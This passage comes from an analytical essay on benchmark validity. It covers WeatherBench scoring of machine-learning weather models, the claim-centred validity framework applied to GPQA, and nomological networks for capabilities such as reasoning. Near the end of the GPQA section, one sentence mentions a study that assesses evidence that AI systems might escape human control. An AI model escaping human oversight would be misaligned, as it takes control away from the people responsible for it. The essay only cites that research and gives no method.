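Rasp and colleagues reduced this to a coarse grid of 32 by 64 points, about 625 km apart at the equator. Models could train on data from 1979 to 2016 and had to forecast the weather in 2017 and 2018, three and five days ahead. The two main targets were the temperature about 1.5 km up and, in effect, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. That height is usually around 5.5 km, and its highs and lows trace the large-scale weather pattern. The table gives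 the typical errors of some simple forecasts and of ECMWF's own model, with the second target converted to metres.

| Forecast | Height error, 3 / 5 days | Temperature error, 3 / 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Same weather as today | 95 / 105 m | 4.2 / 4.6 °C |
| Average for the calendar week | 83 m | 3.5 °C |
| Linear regression | 71 / 80 m | 3.2 / 3.4 °C |
| Small neural network | 64 / 77 m | 2.9 / 3.4 °C |
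| ECMWF's operational model | 16 / 34 m | 1.4 / 2.0 °C |

At three days the neural network's height error was four times that of ECMWF's model, and at five days the network barely improved on the calendar average. By 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on ERA5, had beaten ECMWF's best single forecast on 90% of 1,380 targets. Each target combined a variable, an altitude and a lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). Freiesleben and Zezulka cite this comparison. A result like it could easily persuade a user to switch models.

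### How WeatherBench 2 scores a forecast

*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) replaced the coarse test with one close to the routine checks at weather centres. Models forecast up to about two weeks ahead, starting from midnight and noon UTC on every day of 2020. The software averages each forecast onto a grid of 121 by 240 points, so that models with coarse grids aren't at a disadvantage. Four of the eight headline variables describe conditions higher in the atmosphere, and the other four are temperature, wind speed, pressure and 24-hour precipitation at the surface.

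For most of these, the main metric for a single forecast is the root mean squared error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{TIJ}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_i\,(f_{tij}-o_{tij})^2}$$

Here $f_{tij}$ is the forecast for time $t$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid, and $o_{tij}$ is the reference value. The weight $w_i$ corrects for the smaller size of grid cells near the poles. The anomaly correlation coefficient instead measures whether a forecast departs from normal weather in the same places and directions as the reference does. For precipitation, a score called SEEPS sorts each day into dry, light or heavy and penalizes forecasts in the wrong category.

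The benchmark compares models with two physical baselines from ECMWF. HRES was a single forecast on a fine grid, with points about 9 km apart. ENS is an ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different states of the atmosphere, plus one control forecast that starts from the unaltered state. If 40 of the 50 predict rain in Paris on Friday, a forecaster can put the chance of rain at about 80%.

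Freiesleben and Zezulka mix up the two baselines. They describe HRES as an ensemble and list it among the models that provide the uncertainty estimates energy planners need. In 2020, a planner would have had to use ENS for those estimates. An upgrade may have added to the confusion, since HRES stopped being a separate forecast in 2023 and became the ensemble's control run, according to Google Research's *FAQ*. But a control run is still a single forecast, so neither HRES nor GraphCast alone would give the planner an estimate of uncertainty.

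### One public test year

Freiesleben and Zezulka also write that WeatherBench's evaluation data change every year, but WeatherBench 2's main scores still use data from 2020, as they did at launch. Yearly changes would strongly support generalization, because developers couldn't keep tuning their models to the same weather. WeatherBench 2's *Official Evaluation*, which gives the scripts behind the website's scores, includes the note "Only 2020 results are shown". Researchers were still testing new models on 2020 data in April and October 2026, in *U-Cast* (2026) and *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026).

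Users of the newer scoring software can score forecasts for other years by changing a setting, as WeatherBench-X's *Reproducing the WeatherBench scores* explains. *Beyond the record* (2026) used forecasts for 2022 from the WeatherBench 2 archive, but few models have forecasts for a common year outside all their training periods, which limited its comparison.

The listed models were also trained on different periods. For most of the early ones, the training data ended in 2017 or 2019, but according to Google Research, WeatherMesh 4 was trained on data from 1971 to 2019 and from 2021 to 2023. This leaves out 2020, but a ten-day forecast that starts in the last ten days of December 2020 ends in January 2021, which is in the training data. Only 20 of the 732 starting times are affected, so the effect on the score is probably small.

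Repeated tuning is a bigger concern. Developers have had years to learn which designs do well on the 2020 data, and under WeatherBench 2's submission guide, teams may run the public scoring code themselves and send in the results. ImageNet's rankings held up despite this kind of reuse, but weather models predict quantities, and Liao and colleagues thought overfitting might be worse for such tasks.

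Rasp and colleagues compared scores for 2018 and 2020 and found only small relative differences. This is good evidence that 2020 was not an unusual year, but weaker evidence against tuning, since the 2018 data were also public. All models also face the same weather, so much of the effect of an easy or difficult year cancels out in comparisons between them. Large gaps between models are therefore probably real, but a narrow lead on a year that everyone has studied is weak evidence that one model is better.

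One year of data is also too little for testing forecasts of hurricanes or heat waves, according to Rasp and colleagues. In 2020 a persistent heat wave settled over Siberia, and every model's forecasts there were too cold on average. The researchers warn against reading much into regional errors like this one.

Weather forecasts can be tested against weather that hasn't happened yet, so nobody can tune a model to the test data. Most benchmarks lack this safeguard. In the AI Weather Quest, described in ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts*, teams submit real-time forecasts every week.

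### Why squared error rewards blurred forecasts

Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on either cell A or cell B of a grid, with equal chance. One forecaster predicts 20 mm in A and none in B. Half the time this is exactly right, and half the time both cells are wrong by 20 mm, a squared error of 400 each, so the expected squared error is 200 per cell. Another forecaster predicts 10 mm in both cells. Each cell is then always wrong by 10 mm, a squared error of 100. The second forecast has half the expected squared error, even though it describes weather that cannot happen and would never trigger a flood warning set at, say, 15 mm.

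As in the Fragile Families Challenge, a forecaster with a given set of information can reduce error only to that of the best possible prediction from that information. For squared error, that prediction is the average outcome, which is 10 mm in each cell. If the storm hits A with probability $p$, the best forecast for A by this metric is $20p$ mm, which exceeds 15 mm only when $p$ is above 75%, though many people would want a flood warning at a much lower probability.

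Developers of models such as GraphCast train them to minimize this kind of error. The further ahead these models forecast, the more possible outcomes they have to average over, and the smoother their forecasts tend to become. Rasp and colleagues found that, for most variables, small-scale variation in the machine learning models' forecasts dropped significantly between six hours and three days ahead. In a case study of Hurricane Laura, which struck in August 2020, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather (a similar model from Huawei) predicted the track fairly well but failed to predict how strong the winds would be or how low the pressure would fall.

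Averaging the 50 ENS forecasts has the same effect. Rasp and colleagues note that this average is not a realistic forecast, just as 10 mm in both cells isn't. It still has a lower root mean squared error than HRES at lead times beyond about two days for pressure and temperature and about 12 hours for wind and humidity.

Blurring therefore probably explains some of GraphCast's lead over HRES, but it can't explain all of it, because GraphCast and the other leading machine learning models also had lower errors than the ENS average for the first three to six days. If smoothness were their only advantage, they should have had higher errors than the ENS average, which is also smooth and is based on ECMWF's own physics.

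For precipitation, the ranking depends on the metric. HRES came first on SEEPS, and smoother forecasts did worse because they often put rain in the wrong category. The order was reversed on root mean squared error. Limiting the inference to rankings, as with ImageNet, therefore doesn't work for rain, because a ranking is only meaningful once the user has decided which kind of error matters.

A forecaster can avoid the choice between a bold guess and a blurred one by giving probabilities. WeatherBench 2 scores such forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score:

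$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

$X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast, $Y$ is the outcome, and a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives each cell an even chance of 20 mm or nothing. A draw from that forecast misses the outcome by 10 mm on average, and two draws differ by 10 mm on average, so the score is 10 − 5 = 5 mm. For a single-valued forecast the second term is zero, and the bold guess and the blurred one both score 10 mm. The probabilistic forecast scores better, and the flood service learns from it that each cell has a 50% chance of passing its threshold.

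Even this score leaves out something that matters to users, because it treats each cell separately. Two ensembles can have the same score but give very different forecasts for a river that drains both cells. In the first, every member puts the storm in either A or B, so the ensemble correctly predicts 20 mm in total. In the second, each cell gets rain independently in half the members, so the ensemble gives a 25% chance of 40 mm and a 25% chance of no rain. Rasp and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and write that a better score does not automatically mean a more useful forecast.

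Freiesleben and Zezulka say that current benchmark evaluations largely leave out uncertainty. That is true of the first WeatherBench, but WeatherBench 2 has included an ensemble baseline and probabilistic scores from the start.

### Physical realism and the missing butterfly effect

A model can also predict each variable well while getting the combination wrong. Suppose the wind will blow at 10 metres per second from either the west or the south, with equal chance. A model that minimizes squared error separately for the westerly and southerly components will predict 5 metres per second for each. Combined, these give a south-westerly wind of about 7 metres per second, which is too slow in either case. The power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed, so a wind farm operator relying on this forecast would expect roughly a third of the power available. Rasp and colleagues found such a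 bias in GraphCast, whose wind speeds became too low as the lead time grew, although its forecasts of the separate components did not have this bias.

Freiesleben and Zezulka cite two studies that raise broader doubts of this kind. Massimo Bonavita questioned the physical realism of machine learning forecasts in *On some limitations of current machine learning weather prediction models* (2024). Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) tested such models for the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors in the starting state, and found it missing.

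In the atmosphere, very small errors grow much faster than large ones, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. If errors of every size doubled in two days, each halving of the error in the starting data would add two days of useful forecast, and good enough instruments would allow forecasts months ahead. But if the first halving adds two days, the next one day, the next 12 hours and so on, all possible improvements together add less than four days. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a model without the fast early growth would greatly overestimate the benefit of better measurements.

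WeatherBench can't detect this flaw, because it scores forecasts against what happened and doesn't test how a model responds to a small change in its starting state. The flaw may not affect a farmer who wants Thursday's temperature, but it could badly mislead a researcher who wants to study predictability, or to build an ensemble by slightly altering the starting state. It was still an open question in August 2026, when *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) asked in its subtitle whether such behaviour is a feature or a bug of accurate models.

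### From the benchmark to a user's decision

The verdict on extrapolation is unclear, but there is better evidence on some kinds of change than on others. Rasp and colleagues found that the relative differences between models were consistent when they scored forecasts on finer or coarser grids.

Rasp and colleagues also examined a problem that Freiesleben and Zezulka raise: models on the benchmark start from better data than they would have in real use. For a forecast that starts at midnight, ERA5 uses observations from up to nine hours later, which a forecaster working in real time wouldn't have. ECMWF's operational estimate of the starting state uses observations from no more than three hours later. GraphCast's developers had found that the longer window could change its error by up to 5%. But when Rasp and colleagues scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from the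 operational data, the results were very similar to the original ones, so the advantage seems minor, at least for these two models.

The test leaves out other things a user may need. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's energy example, a planner who expects too much sunshine risks a blackout, while one who expects too little gets a temporary oversupply, so overestimates should be penalized more heavily. (The preprint recommends this penalty but swaps the two consequences in its explanation.) The headline scores penalize overestimates and underestimates equally, and solar radiation is not among the eight variables. A planner may also need forecasts on a finer grid than ERA5's, which the benchmark cannot test, or a model whose workings a regulator can understand. Computing time matters too, and machine learning has the advantage there. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one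 specialized chip, while a 15-day run of ECMWF's model takes about 50 minutes on 64 large computing nodes.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that WeatherBench scores can inform a decision to deploy a model but can't justify it by themselves. Rasp and colleagues, who created the benchmark, similarly write that no set of metrics will ever fully describe a good forecast, and that people should use WeatherBench 2 to compare approaches on different aspects without ranking them on a single leaderboard. The Google Research page includes the question of which model is currently best, but the answer there doesn't name one.

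### Why weather is still the easier case

Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right. A five-day forecast can be checked after five days, and WeatherBench 2 has 732 forecast starting times in one year. The Fragile Families researchers had to wait 15 years for the outcomes.

Physical theory also defines the quantities being forecast. Temperature and pressure mean the same thing to ECMWF, Google and farmers. They are criteria, so interpreting an error of two degrees doesn't require a theory of a hidden ability. The best support for the conceptualization verdict is that the task is to predict known physical quantities, using variables and metrics that follow those already used by the World Meteorological Organization and the main weather centres.

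Researchers can also use theory to roughly estimate the best possible score. Rasp and colleagues cite estimates that mid-latitude weather can be predicted at most about 15 days ahead, compared with about 10 in current practice. Roughly half of that five-day gain would have to come from better models and the other half from better starting data. Sociologists had no comparable estimate for the Fragile Families Challenge.

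"Good forecasting" is much broader than any of these quantities. People again disagree about what to count and how to weigh it, but they can at least argue using the same weather record.

### Reanalysis in place of observations

That record is partly the product of a model. Suppose ERA5 gives a temperature of 18 °C for a mountain valley where a thermometer reads 20 °C. A forecast of 18 °C gets a perfect score, while a forecast of 20 °C gets an error of two degrees even though it is right about the valley. A model trained on ERA5 can learn its errors along with the weather and score better for repeating them, which is an example of what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance.

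The scores show traces of this. The errors of machine learning models zigzag every six hours, which Rasp and colleagues attribute to how ECMWF builds ERA5. From midnight to 6 a.m., a model only has to imitate the physical model behind the reanalysis. In the next six hours, it also has to predict how ECMWF will correct that physical model with new observations, which is harder. Low errors in the first hours therefore partly reflect how well the machine learning model imitates the physical one.

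The choice of reference data also complicates comparisons between machine learning and physics-based models. ERA5 and the operational starting data differ slightly, so HRES would begin with an error above zero if it were scored against ERA5. To avoid this, the benchmark scores ECMWF's operational forecasts against ECMWF's own operational analysis, and most machine learning models against ERA5. This is fairer to HRES, but it means the two kinds of model are scored against slightly different references. The difference matters most in the first few days of a forecast, although some of it persists longer for surface temperature.

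How much this matters depends on the variable. Reanalysis represents large-scale pressure, upper-level temperature and wind well. It is less reliable near the ground, especially in mountains. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026), for example, uses a model trained on ERA5 to find a fault in ERA5. Precipitation is the worst case. ECMWF does not feed rain measurements directly into ERA5, so its rainfall is largely what the physical model produces in the given conditions, and it often differs a lot from gauge readings. Google Research advises against judging precipitation forecasts with such data, though its own scorecards do so to demonstrate the method.

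Weather services also check their forecasts directly against measurements from weather stations, and Rasp and colleagues planned to add this to the benchmark. But stations are scarce in some regions and vary in quality, and each measures only a single spot. One value in ERA5 represents an area of up to about 800 square kilometres, so a rain gauge reading and a forecast can differ even when neither is wrong.

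## The claim-centred position: evidence matched to the kind of claim

An AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, can probably also solve linear algebra exercises from a university textbook. Concluding that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is a much bigger step, since that also involves common sense, adaptability and an awareness of one's own thinking. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) opens with this pair of claims. Both rest on the same benchmark score, so people have to work out what kind of claim they are making before they can tell how much evidence it needs.

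### From instrument to claim

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish four things that discussions of benchmarks often conflate. A measurement instrument is a tool for making observations or assigning values, such as a benchmark, a user study or an expert's assessment. A measurement is the resulting value, for example 39% of answers correct. An evaluation interprets that value in a context, for example as a sign of how well a system handles hard science questions. A claim is what someone asserts or decides on that basis, for example that the system is ready to help in a laboratory.

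One of their examples is a test that counts how often a language model gives harmful answers. The count is a measurement. If the test uses high-stakes medical conversations, researchers can interpret the result as an evaluation of the model's safety in medicine. A company that then calls the model trustworthy is making a claim, which can be wrong even if the count is right, for instance because the test covered only some of the ways medical advice does harm.

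There is little difference between measurement and evaluation, and Salaudeen and colleagues treat an accuracy score as both in their main example. It is more useful to distinguish what someone measured from what they claim. Even if a critic shows that IMO problems are a poor measure of reasoning, the scores could still support the claim about textbook exercises. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly narrow a conclusion until the evidence supports it.

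### Five forms of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues sort the evidence for a claim under five headings from the literature on psychological testing.

| Form | What has to hold | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers the relevant parts of its subject in sensible proportions | Whole topics are missing |
| Criterion | Scores predict a later outcome (predictive validity) or agree with an accepted standard at the time (concurrent validity) | All the scores are so close together that no relationship can show |
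| Construct | The parts of the test fit together as the construct should (structural validity); scores correlate with measures of the same or related constructs (convergent) and not with measures of unrelated ones (discriminant) | High scores come from memorized answers |
| External | The result holds in other settings, populations and periods | The test conditions are unrealistic |
| Consequential | Decisions that rely on the score have the intended effects | Developers learn to game the test |

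Content validity corresponds roughly to Freiesleben and Zezulka's conceptualization inference, external validity to extrapolation, and consequential validity to decision. Criterion validity has no separate counterpart in their list. Salaudeen and colleagues, in turn, have no heading for generalization, the step from the test items to the population they are drawn from. They list overfitting to a reused test set as a risk to consequential validity, which is odd because reuse can inflate a score whether or not anyone acts on the result.

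### Three questions about a claim

To find out which forms of validity matter most, someone with a claim and a score answers three questions:

1. Is the claim about a criterion, which people can measure directly, or about a construct, which they can't?
2. Did the test measure the very thing that the claim is about?
3. If it didn't, does the score support the claim directly, or only by way of a construct in between?

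Every claim needs checks of content and external validity. If the test measured the criterion itself, those two checks provide most of the evidence needed. A claim about a different criterion also needs criterion validity, meaning evidence that what was measured predicts that criterion. If that evidence is unobtainable, the argument has to rely on a construct and therefore needs construct validity. Claims about a construct itself need construct validity too. Salaudeen and colleagues still regard all five forms of validity as necessary for every claim, but they think some claims satisfy some of them trivially.

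Small differences in how a claim is worded can change which evidence supports it. ImageNet scores, for example, may serve as evidence about a trained model or about the design behind it. Salaudeen and colleagues assess a claim about designs, so they count the ImageNot experiment, which retrained every design on new images, as evidence of external validity. They set aside Recht and colleagues' new test set because it was used on models that were already trained. They are less careful about criterion validity. They describe the evidence that ImageNet scores predict success on later tasks as robust, and give wildlife classification as an example. Fang and colleagues' mixed results on practical datasets, including wildlife photographs, are a reason for more caution.

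Four of the paper's co-authors wrote a shorter version for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It reduces the procedure to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. An arithmetic test can support the claim that a model is good enough to use as a calculator, but gives little support to the claim that it is intelligent. Such claims also matter to governments, since Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Developers of those models have extra obligations.

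### GPQA: from similar questions to general reasoning

The main worked example is GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark of 2023. Experts wrote its 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes found afterwards. Skilled people from outside the field got only 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 got 39%. Random guessing would get about 25%.

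Suppose someone claims only that a model will be about as accurate on similar multiple-choice questions as it was on GPQA. This claim is about a criterion, which the test measured. That experts wrote the questions is good evidence of content validity, but nobody had mapped the questions against the subfields of each science to check for over- or underrepresentation. To establish external validity, researchers would have to compare GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests and other question formats, which they had not done.

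A claim about answering scientific questions in general is also about a criterion, but a different one. It needs evidence that models with higher GPQA scores do better on other tests of scientific knowledge, such as the qualifying exams that PhD students sit. Nobody had tested this. Salaudeen and colleagues offer the experts' scores as support for concurrent validity, but the support is weak. The gap between 65% and 34% shows that the questions separate trained people from untrained ones, but not that a model with 60% would pass more exams than a model with 50%. Researchers could find that out only by giving both tests to many models.

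The third claim is that a model with a high GPQA score will diagnose patients accurately. Here the argument runs from GPQA accuracy to scientific reasoning, from there to medical reasoning, and from there to correct diagnoses. Each link needs support, and none had any. Even good links can add up to a weak connection. Suppose GPQA scores correlate .7 with scientific reasoning, scientific reasoning correlates .6 with medical reasoning, and medical reasoning correlates .7 with diagnostic accuracy. If nothing else connects the two ends, GPQA scores correlate with diagnostic accuracy at

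$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \approx 0.29$$

and account for less than 9% of the differences between models. Researchers could avoid the whole detour by giving the models real cases to diagnose and comparing the results with their GPQA scores.

The broadest claim is that models have a general ability to reason. Companies do make claims close to this one. Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce a table in which Anthropic listed GPQA under graduate-level reasoning. Since reasoning is a construct, the claim needs all five forms of validity, and most of the evidence was missing:

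- Multiple-choice questions from three sciences leave out much of what people call reasoning, such as legal argument and mathematical proof, so structural validity was unclear.
- Nobody had correlated GPQA scores with scores on dedicated tests of reasoning, such as the logic questions in the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Convergent validity was therefore unknown.
- Nobody had separated reasoning from knowledge and memory, so discriminant validity was unknown too. The outsiders' poor results show that half an hour of searching is no substitute for training in a field, but a language model has read far more than anyone can look up in half an hour.

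To separate reasoning from memorization, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of questions or tests whose scores rise and fall together.

In an appendix they grade three of the claims, leaving out the medical one:

| Claim from GPQA accuracy | Content | Criterion | Construct | External | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers multiple-choice questions in the three sciences | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable (not needed) | Reasonable | Caution |
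| Answers specialized scientific questions | Caution | Caution | Caution | Caution | Caution |
| Has general reasoning abilities | Caution | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient | Caution |

They call these grades subjective, and some are hard to follow. In the top row, external validity is graded "reasonable", although the main text describes GPQA's generalizability as unverified. In the bottom row, consequential validity gets a milder grade than the evidence for the claim. Yet people who believe an unsupported claim about reasoning may replace workers with a system that can't do their jobs, as the paper warns.

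The grades also don't determine what anyone should do. Salaudeen and colleagues advise deciding in advance how much risk to accept, and demanding more evidence where mistakes do more harm. Evidence of reasoning may be strong enough for a puzzle game but far too weak for medical triage, where staff decide which patients to treat first.

A later study, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), applies the framework to evidence that AI systems might escape human control. It keeps the focus on claims and uses three of the five forms of validity (content, construct and external). It adds its own way of combining the three scores because the original framework doesn't include one.

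### What happened to GPQA

GPQA scores have since risen well above 39%. The testing company Vals AI ran a harder subset of 198 questions that expert validators had answered correctly but no more than a third of non-experts had. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the May 2024 version of GPT-4o answered about 50% of them correctly. By September 1, 2026, 26 models had passed 90%, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.45%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%. That lead amounts to half a question out of 198 (Vals AI poses the questions both with and without worked examples). The top 15 models were within three percentage points of each other, which is about the margin of error for a single score at that level.

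These results leave little doubt that models can answer questions like GPQA's. They give much less support to the claim about general reasoning, because a higher score doesn't supply the missing comparisons with other tests. Models may well be able to reason, but showing this requires other evidence.

Some of the original evidence for GPQA's validity has also disappeared. Salaudeen and colleagues counted the gap between experts and AI systems in the benchmark's favour because it made the test more credible and discouraged exaggerated claims, but that gap has closed. It was never strong evidence, because experts could also have outscored the models of 2023 on a test that measured something irrelevant. The same experts' accuracy on the harder subset can't serve as a new human standard, because it is high by design: the subset's makers selected questions that those experts had answered correctly.

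High scores also make it harder to test criterion validity. If every current model scores between 90% and 95%, small chance differences will hide any relationship with exam results. Researchers could include older models, since scores on Vals AI's list go down to 27%. But newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so GPQA scores would then correlate with scores on nearly any task, including tasks unrelated to science.

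### The missing network

Salaudeen and colleagues require a nomological network for the claim about general reasoning, which is about a construct, and for the claim about diagnosis, where the test and the outcome depend on different constructs. For a claim about scientific questions in general, a researcher can use such a network instead if a direct comparison with the outcome is impossible.

They illustrate such a network with the Wechsler scale, a family of intelligence tests for people. A diagram connects general intelligence to narrower abilities, and those abilities to particular tests. Arithmetic, for example, tests working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Finding the missing piece in a grid of patterns tests fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. To infer a person's puzzle score from their arithmetic score, a psychologist has to reason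 through both abilities and the relation between them. Salaudeen and colleagues add that this breakdown of intelligence need not apply to AI.

They offer no equivalent for AI. They describe an explicit network for AI constructs as vital but "a missing piece", say that a detailed treatment is beyond their scope, and refer readers to Cronbach and Meehl. Freiesleben nevertheless presents the framework as one that integrates nomological networks, although it only requires such a network and lists checks to run once one exists.

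Those checks are hard to interpret without the network. Suppose that, across a few dozen models, GPQA scores correlate at .8 with both a test of legal reasoning and a general knowledge quiz. A researcher who regards reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities will take the correlation with the quiz as a sign that GPQA measures the wrong thing. Another, who thinks that good reasoners learn more, will have expected it. They disagree about which abilities should correlate, and researchers have to specify this in the network before they look at the results.

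The requirement still gives a reason to treat "this model reasons" as unsupported, and it identifies what a developer would have to supply. But a developer who accepts the whole framework can't use it to show that a model reasons. Freiesleben and Zezulka's framework has the same gap, since their theorization inference needs a theory of the ability in question and they leave that theory to others. The two frameworks are therefore more alike on complex constructs than Freiesleben's contrast between them suggests.

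### Prediction without an agreed construct

People can often validate a claim about a criterion without a theory. Salaudeen and colleagues take this idea from the education researchers Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who in 2007 challenged Messick's view that every kind of validity is part of construct validity. Lissitz and Samuelsen argued that the evidence a test needs depends on its purpose, which may be to help people make useful decisions, support a theory or bring about good outcomes. If IMO scores reliably predict accuracy on linear algebra exercises, people can use them for that purpose even while psychologists and computer scientists still disagree about whether the IMO measures mathematical reasoning or pattern recognition.

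This helps most users of benchmarks, because they usually want to know how well a model will do a particular job. A hospital that wants help with diagnoses can test models on past cases without having to define medical reasoning.

Michael Kane accepted part of this in his reply, *Terminology, Emphasis, and Utility in Validation* (2008). Test developers may interpret scores narrowly, as showing only how well people perform a certain kind of task, but they should then label the test accordingly and not draw broader conclusions from it. By that standard, the name "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A" is acceptable because it describes the questions, but the label "graduate-level reasoning" would need further evidence to support that broader interpretation.

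Researchers can also match evidence to claims while keeping Messick's broad definition. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard (2016) answers the complaint that the definition covers too much to be practical by pointing to Kane's method, in which testers start with the claims that most need investigation. Salaudeen and colleagues could have kept the broad definition and set much the same priorities.

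Another weakness of prediction without a theory is that nobody knows when it will stop working. Suppose GPQA scores predicted exam results among 2024 models, but developers then began training on thousands of GPQA-style questions. Scores might rise while exam results stayed the same. A researcher who knew why scores had predicted exam results could anticipate this, but one who had only the correlation would have to keep checking it. Salaudeen and colleagues do recommend periodic tests after a system is in use.

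### Defining the concept first

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should define what they are measuring before they build a test. It adapts Robert Adcock and David Collier's 2001 scheme. The scheme starts from a background concept, the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word. Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the word to things people can observe. They then build instruments, such as instructions for human raters, and use them to produce measurements. Wallach and colleagues think machine learning researchers usually go straight from the background concept to the instrument.

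Their example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers first choose the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then look in fields such as social psychology and linguistics for patterns that mark such text, for instance comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. A passage's score is the number of times these patterns occur in it. A passage that twice compares women to animals and once compares older people to a disease scores 3.

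Once the definition is written down, people who know nothing about programming can argue with it. One reader may notice that the list omits common slurs, and another may object that adding up the patterns treats them all as equally serious. Wallach and colleagues want to separate these disagreements about the concept from disagreements about the instrument, such as whether crowd workers can recognize the patterns reliably. If researchers skip the definition, they still make the same choices, but in instructions and code that few outsiders will read.

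Salaudeen and colleagues agree that definitions matter, but they often start with an existing test and ask what it can support. This suits someone who has to judge a company's announcement and can't commission a new benchmark. The drawback is that nobody can assess a claim about "general reasoning" without first deciding what the term means. Users of the framework must state their claim explicitly, but Wallach and colleagues give much more guidance on how to do that.

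Defining one concept does not establish a network of relations between concepts. Someone could define reasoning as the ability to draw correct conclusions from stated premises, and measure it by counting correct conclusions, without knowing whether the count should correlate with memory or knowledge. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore want to extend systematization to the relations between concepts, which nobody had yet specified for AI.

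### An illustration: three claims from one forecast score

The same procedure works for weather models, although Salaudeen and colleagues don't apply it to them. Suppose a model's five-day temperature forecasts differed from a reanalysis such as ERA5 by about 2 °C last year, and three people draw different conclusions from this.

A forecaster claims that next year's error will be similar to the test error. Anyone can check this claim after the year ends. It concerns a criterion that the test measured, but in a different year. The forecaster needs content validity, meaning that the score covers the places and seasons in question, and external validity, meaning that the error is stable over time. Scores from several past years would help support external validity, and Rasp and colleagues found that scores for 2018 and 2020 differed little.

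A grid operator claims that the model will save money. Savings are easy to measure and could also serve as a criterion, but the test measured forecast error. The operator therefore needs evidence that lower forecast errors go with lower costs, and this link may be weak. If most of the avoidable costs come from ten very cold evenings, a model that is better only on the other 355 days will save little.

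The distinction between criteria and constructs is also less clear here than in the GPQA example. A saving is the difference between what the operator spent and what it would have spent with the old forecasts, which nobody can observe. The operator can estimate the saving by replaying past purchasing decisions with both sets of forecasts. This requires some assumptions about how staff would have reacted, but no theory of what makes a forecast good.

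If a company spokesperson claims that the model understands the atmosphere, its low error is not enough evidence, because understanding is a construct. The spokesperson also needs to say what else such a model should be able to do. It might be expected to respond realistically to tiny changes in the starting conditions, which Selz and Craig found that machine learning models did not do. A critic may take that as proof that the models don't understand the weather, but the spokesperson may reply that a person can understand the weather without being able to compute how a tiny disturbance grows. Meteorologists have a detailed theory of the atmosphere, but it describes air and water and doesn't specify which abilities are part of understanding them.

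## The nomological position: defining a capability by its relations before testing it

When a company announces that its language model can reason, people tend to understand the word as they would if it described a colleague. They expect a good reasoner to solve maths problems, follow a complicated legal case, and have broad knowledge and a good memory. Since readers will draw such conclusions anyway, Freiesleben wants researchers to write down which ones belong to the meaning of "reasoning" before anyone builds a reasoning benchmark. The resulting account is a nomological network. For claims about reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka require a theory of the ability, and Salaudeen and colleagues require a network, but neither group supplies one.

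### Why Freiesleben rejects the rival accounts

Under Borsboom's causal account, a reasoning benchmark is valid only if models have a reasoning ability and differences in that ability cause differences in their scores. Researchers who claim that people have such an ability can at least point to plausible mechanisms in the brain. Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have a reasoning ability, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability exists.

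A defender of the causal account could accept that models have no such abilities and stop using the words. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because people use words like "reasoning" to describe and predict what a model will do, and the words can be useful whatever happens inside the model. Alternatively, the defender could say that the ability is the behaviour, so that a model's reasoning is just its performance on reasoning tasks. But an ability defined this way is no longer a cause. A model's answers to logic puzzles don't cause its answers to questions about what other people believe, even if the two are correlated. A causal diagram of such "abilities" would only record associations, which a nomological network already does.

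Freiesleben objects that the argument-based account gives too little detail about what is being measured. Suppose a developer wants to conclude from a score on logic puzzles that a model can reason. Under Kane's method, the developer must state the assumptions behind this conclusion, including that the puzzles cover the important parts of reasoning. Checking that assumption requires a list of those parts. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a network, so Freiesleben is asking researchers to start with something that Kane's method eventually requires.

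A nomological network defines reasoning by its relations, specifying which tasks make up reasoning, which other abilities correlate with it and which are independent of it. Researchers can use this definition without deciding whether reasoning exists inside a model, and data can still contradict the proposed relations.

### What Cronbach and Meehl ask of a network

Cronbach and Meehl hold that saying what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. A law may connect two observable things, a construct with something observable, or two constructs with each other, and it may hold only on average. At least some of the laws around a construct must involve observations, or no result could count against the construct. Freiesleben borrows the philosopher Carl Hempel's image of a theory as a net, with constructs as the knots and laws as the threads.

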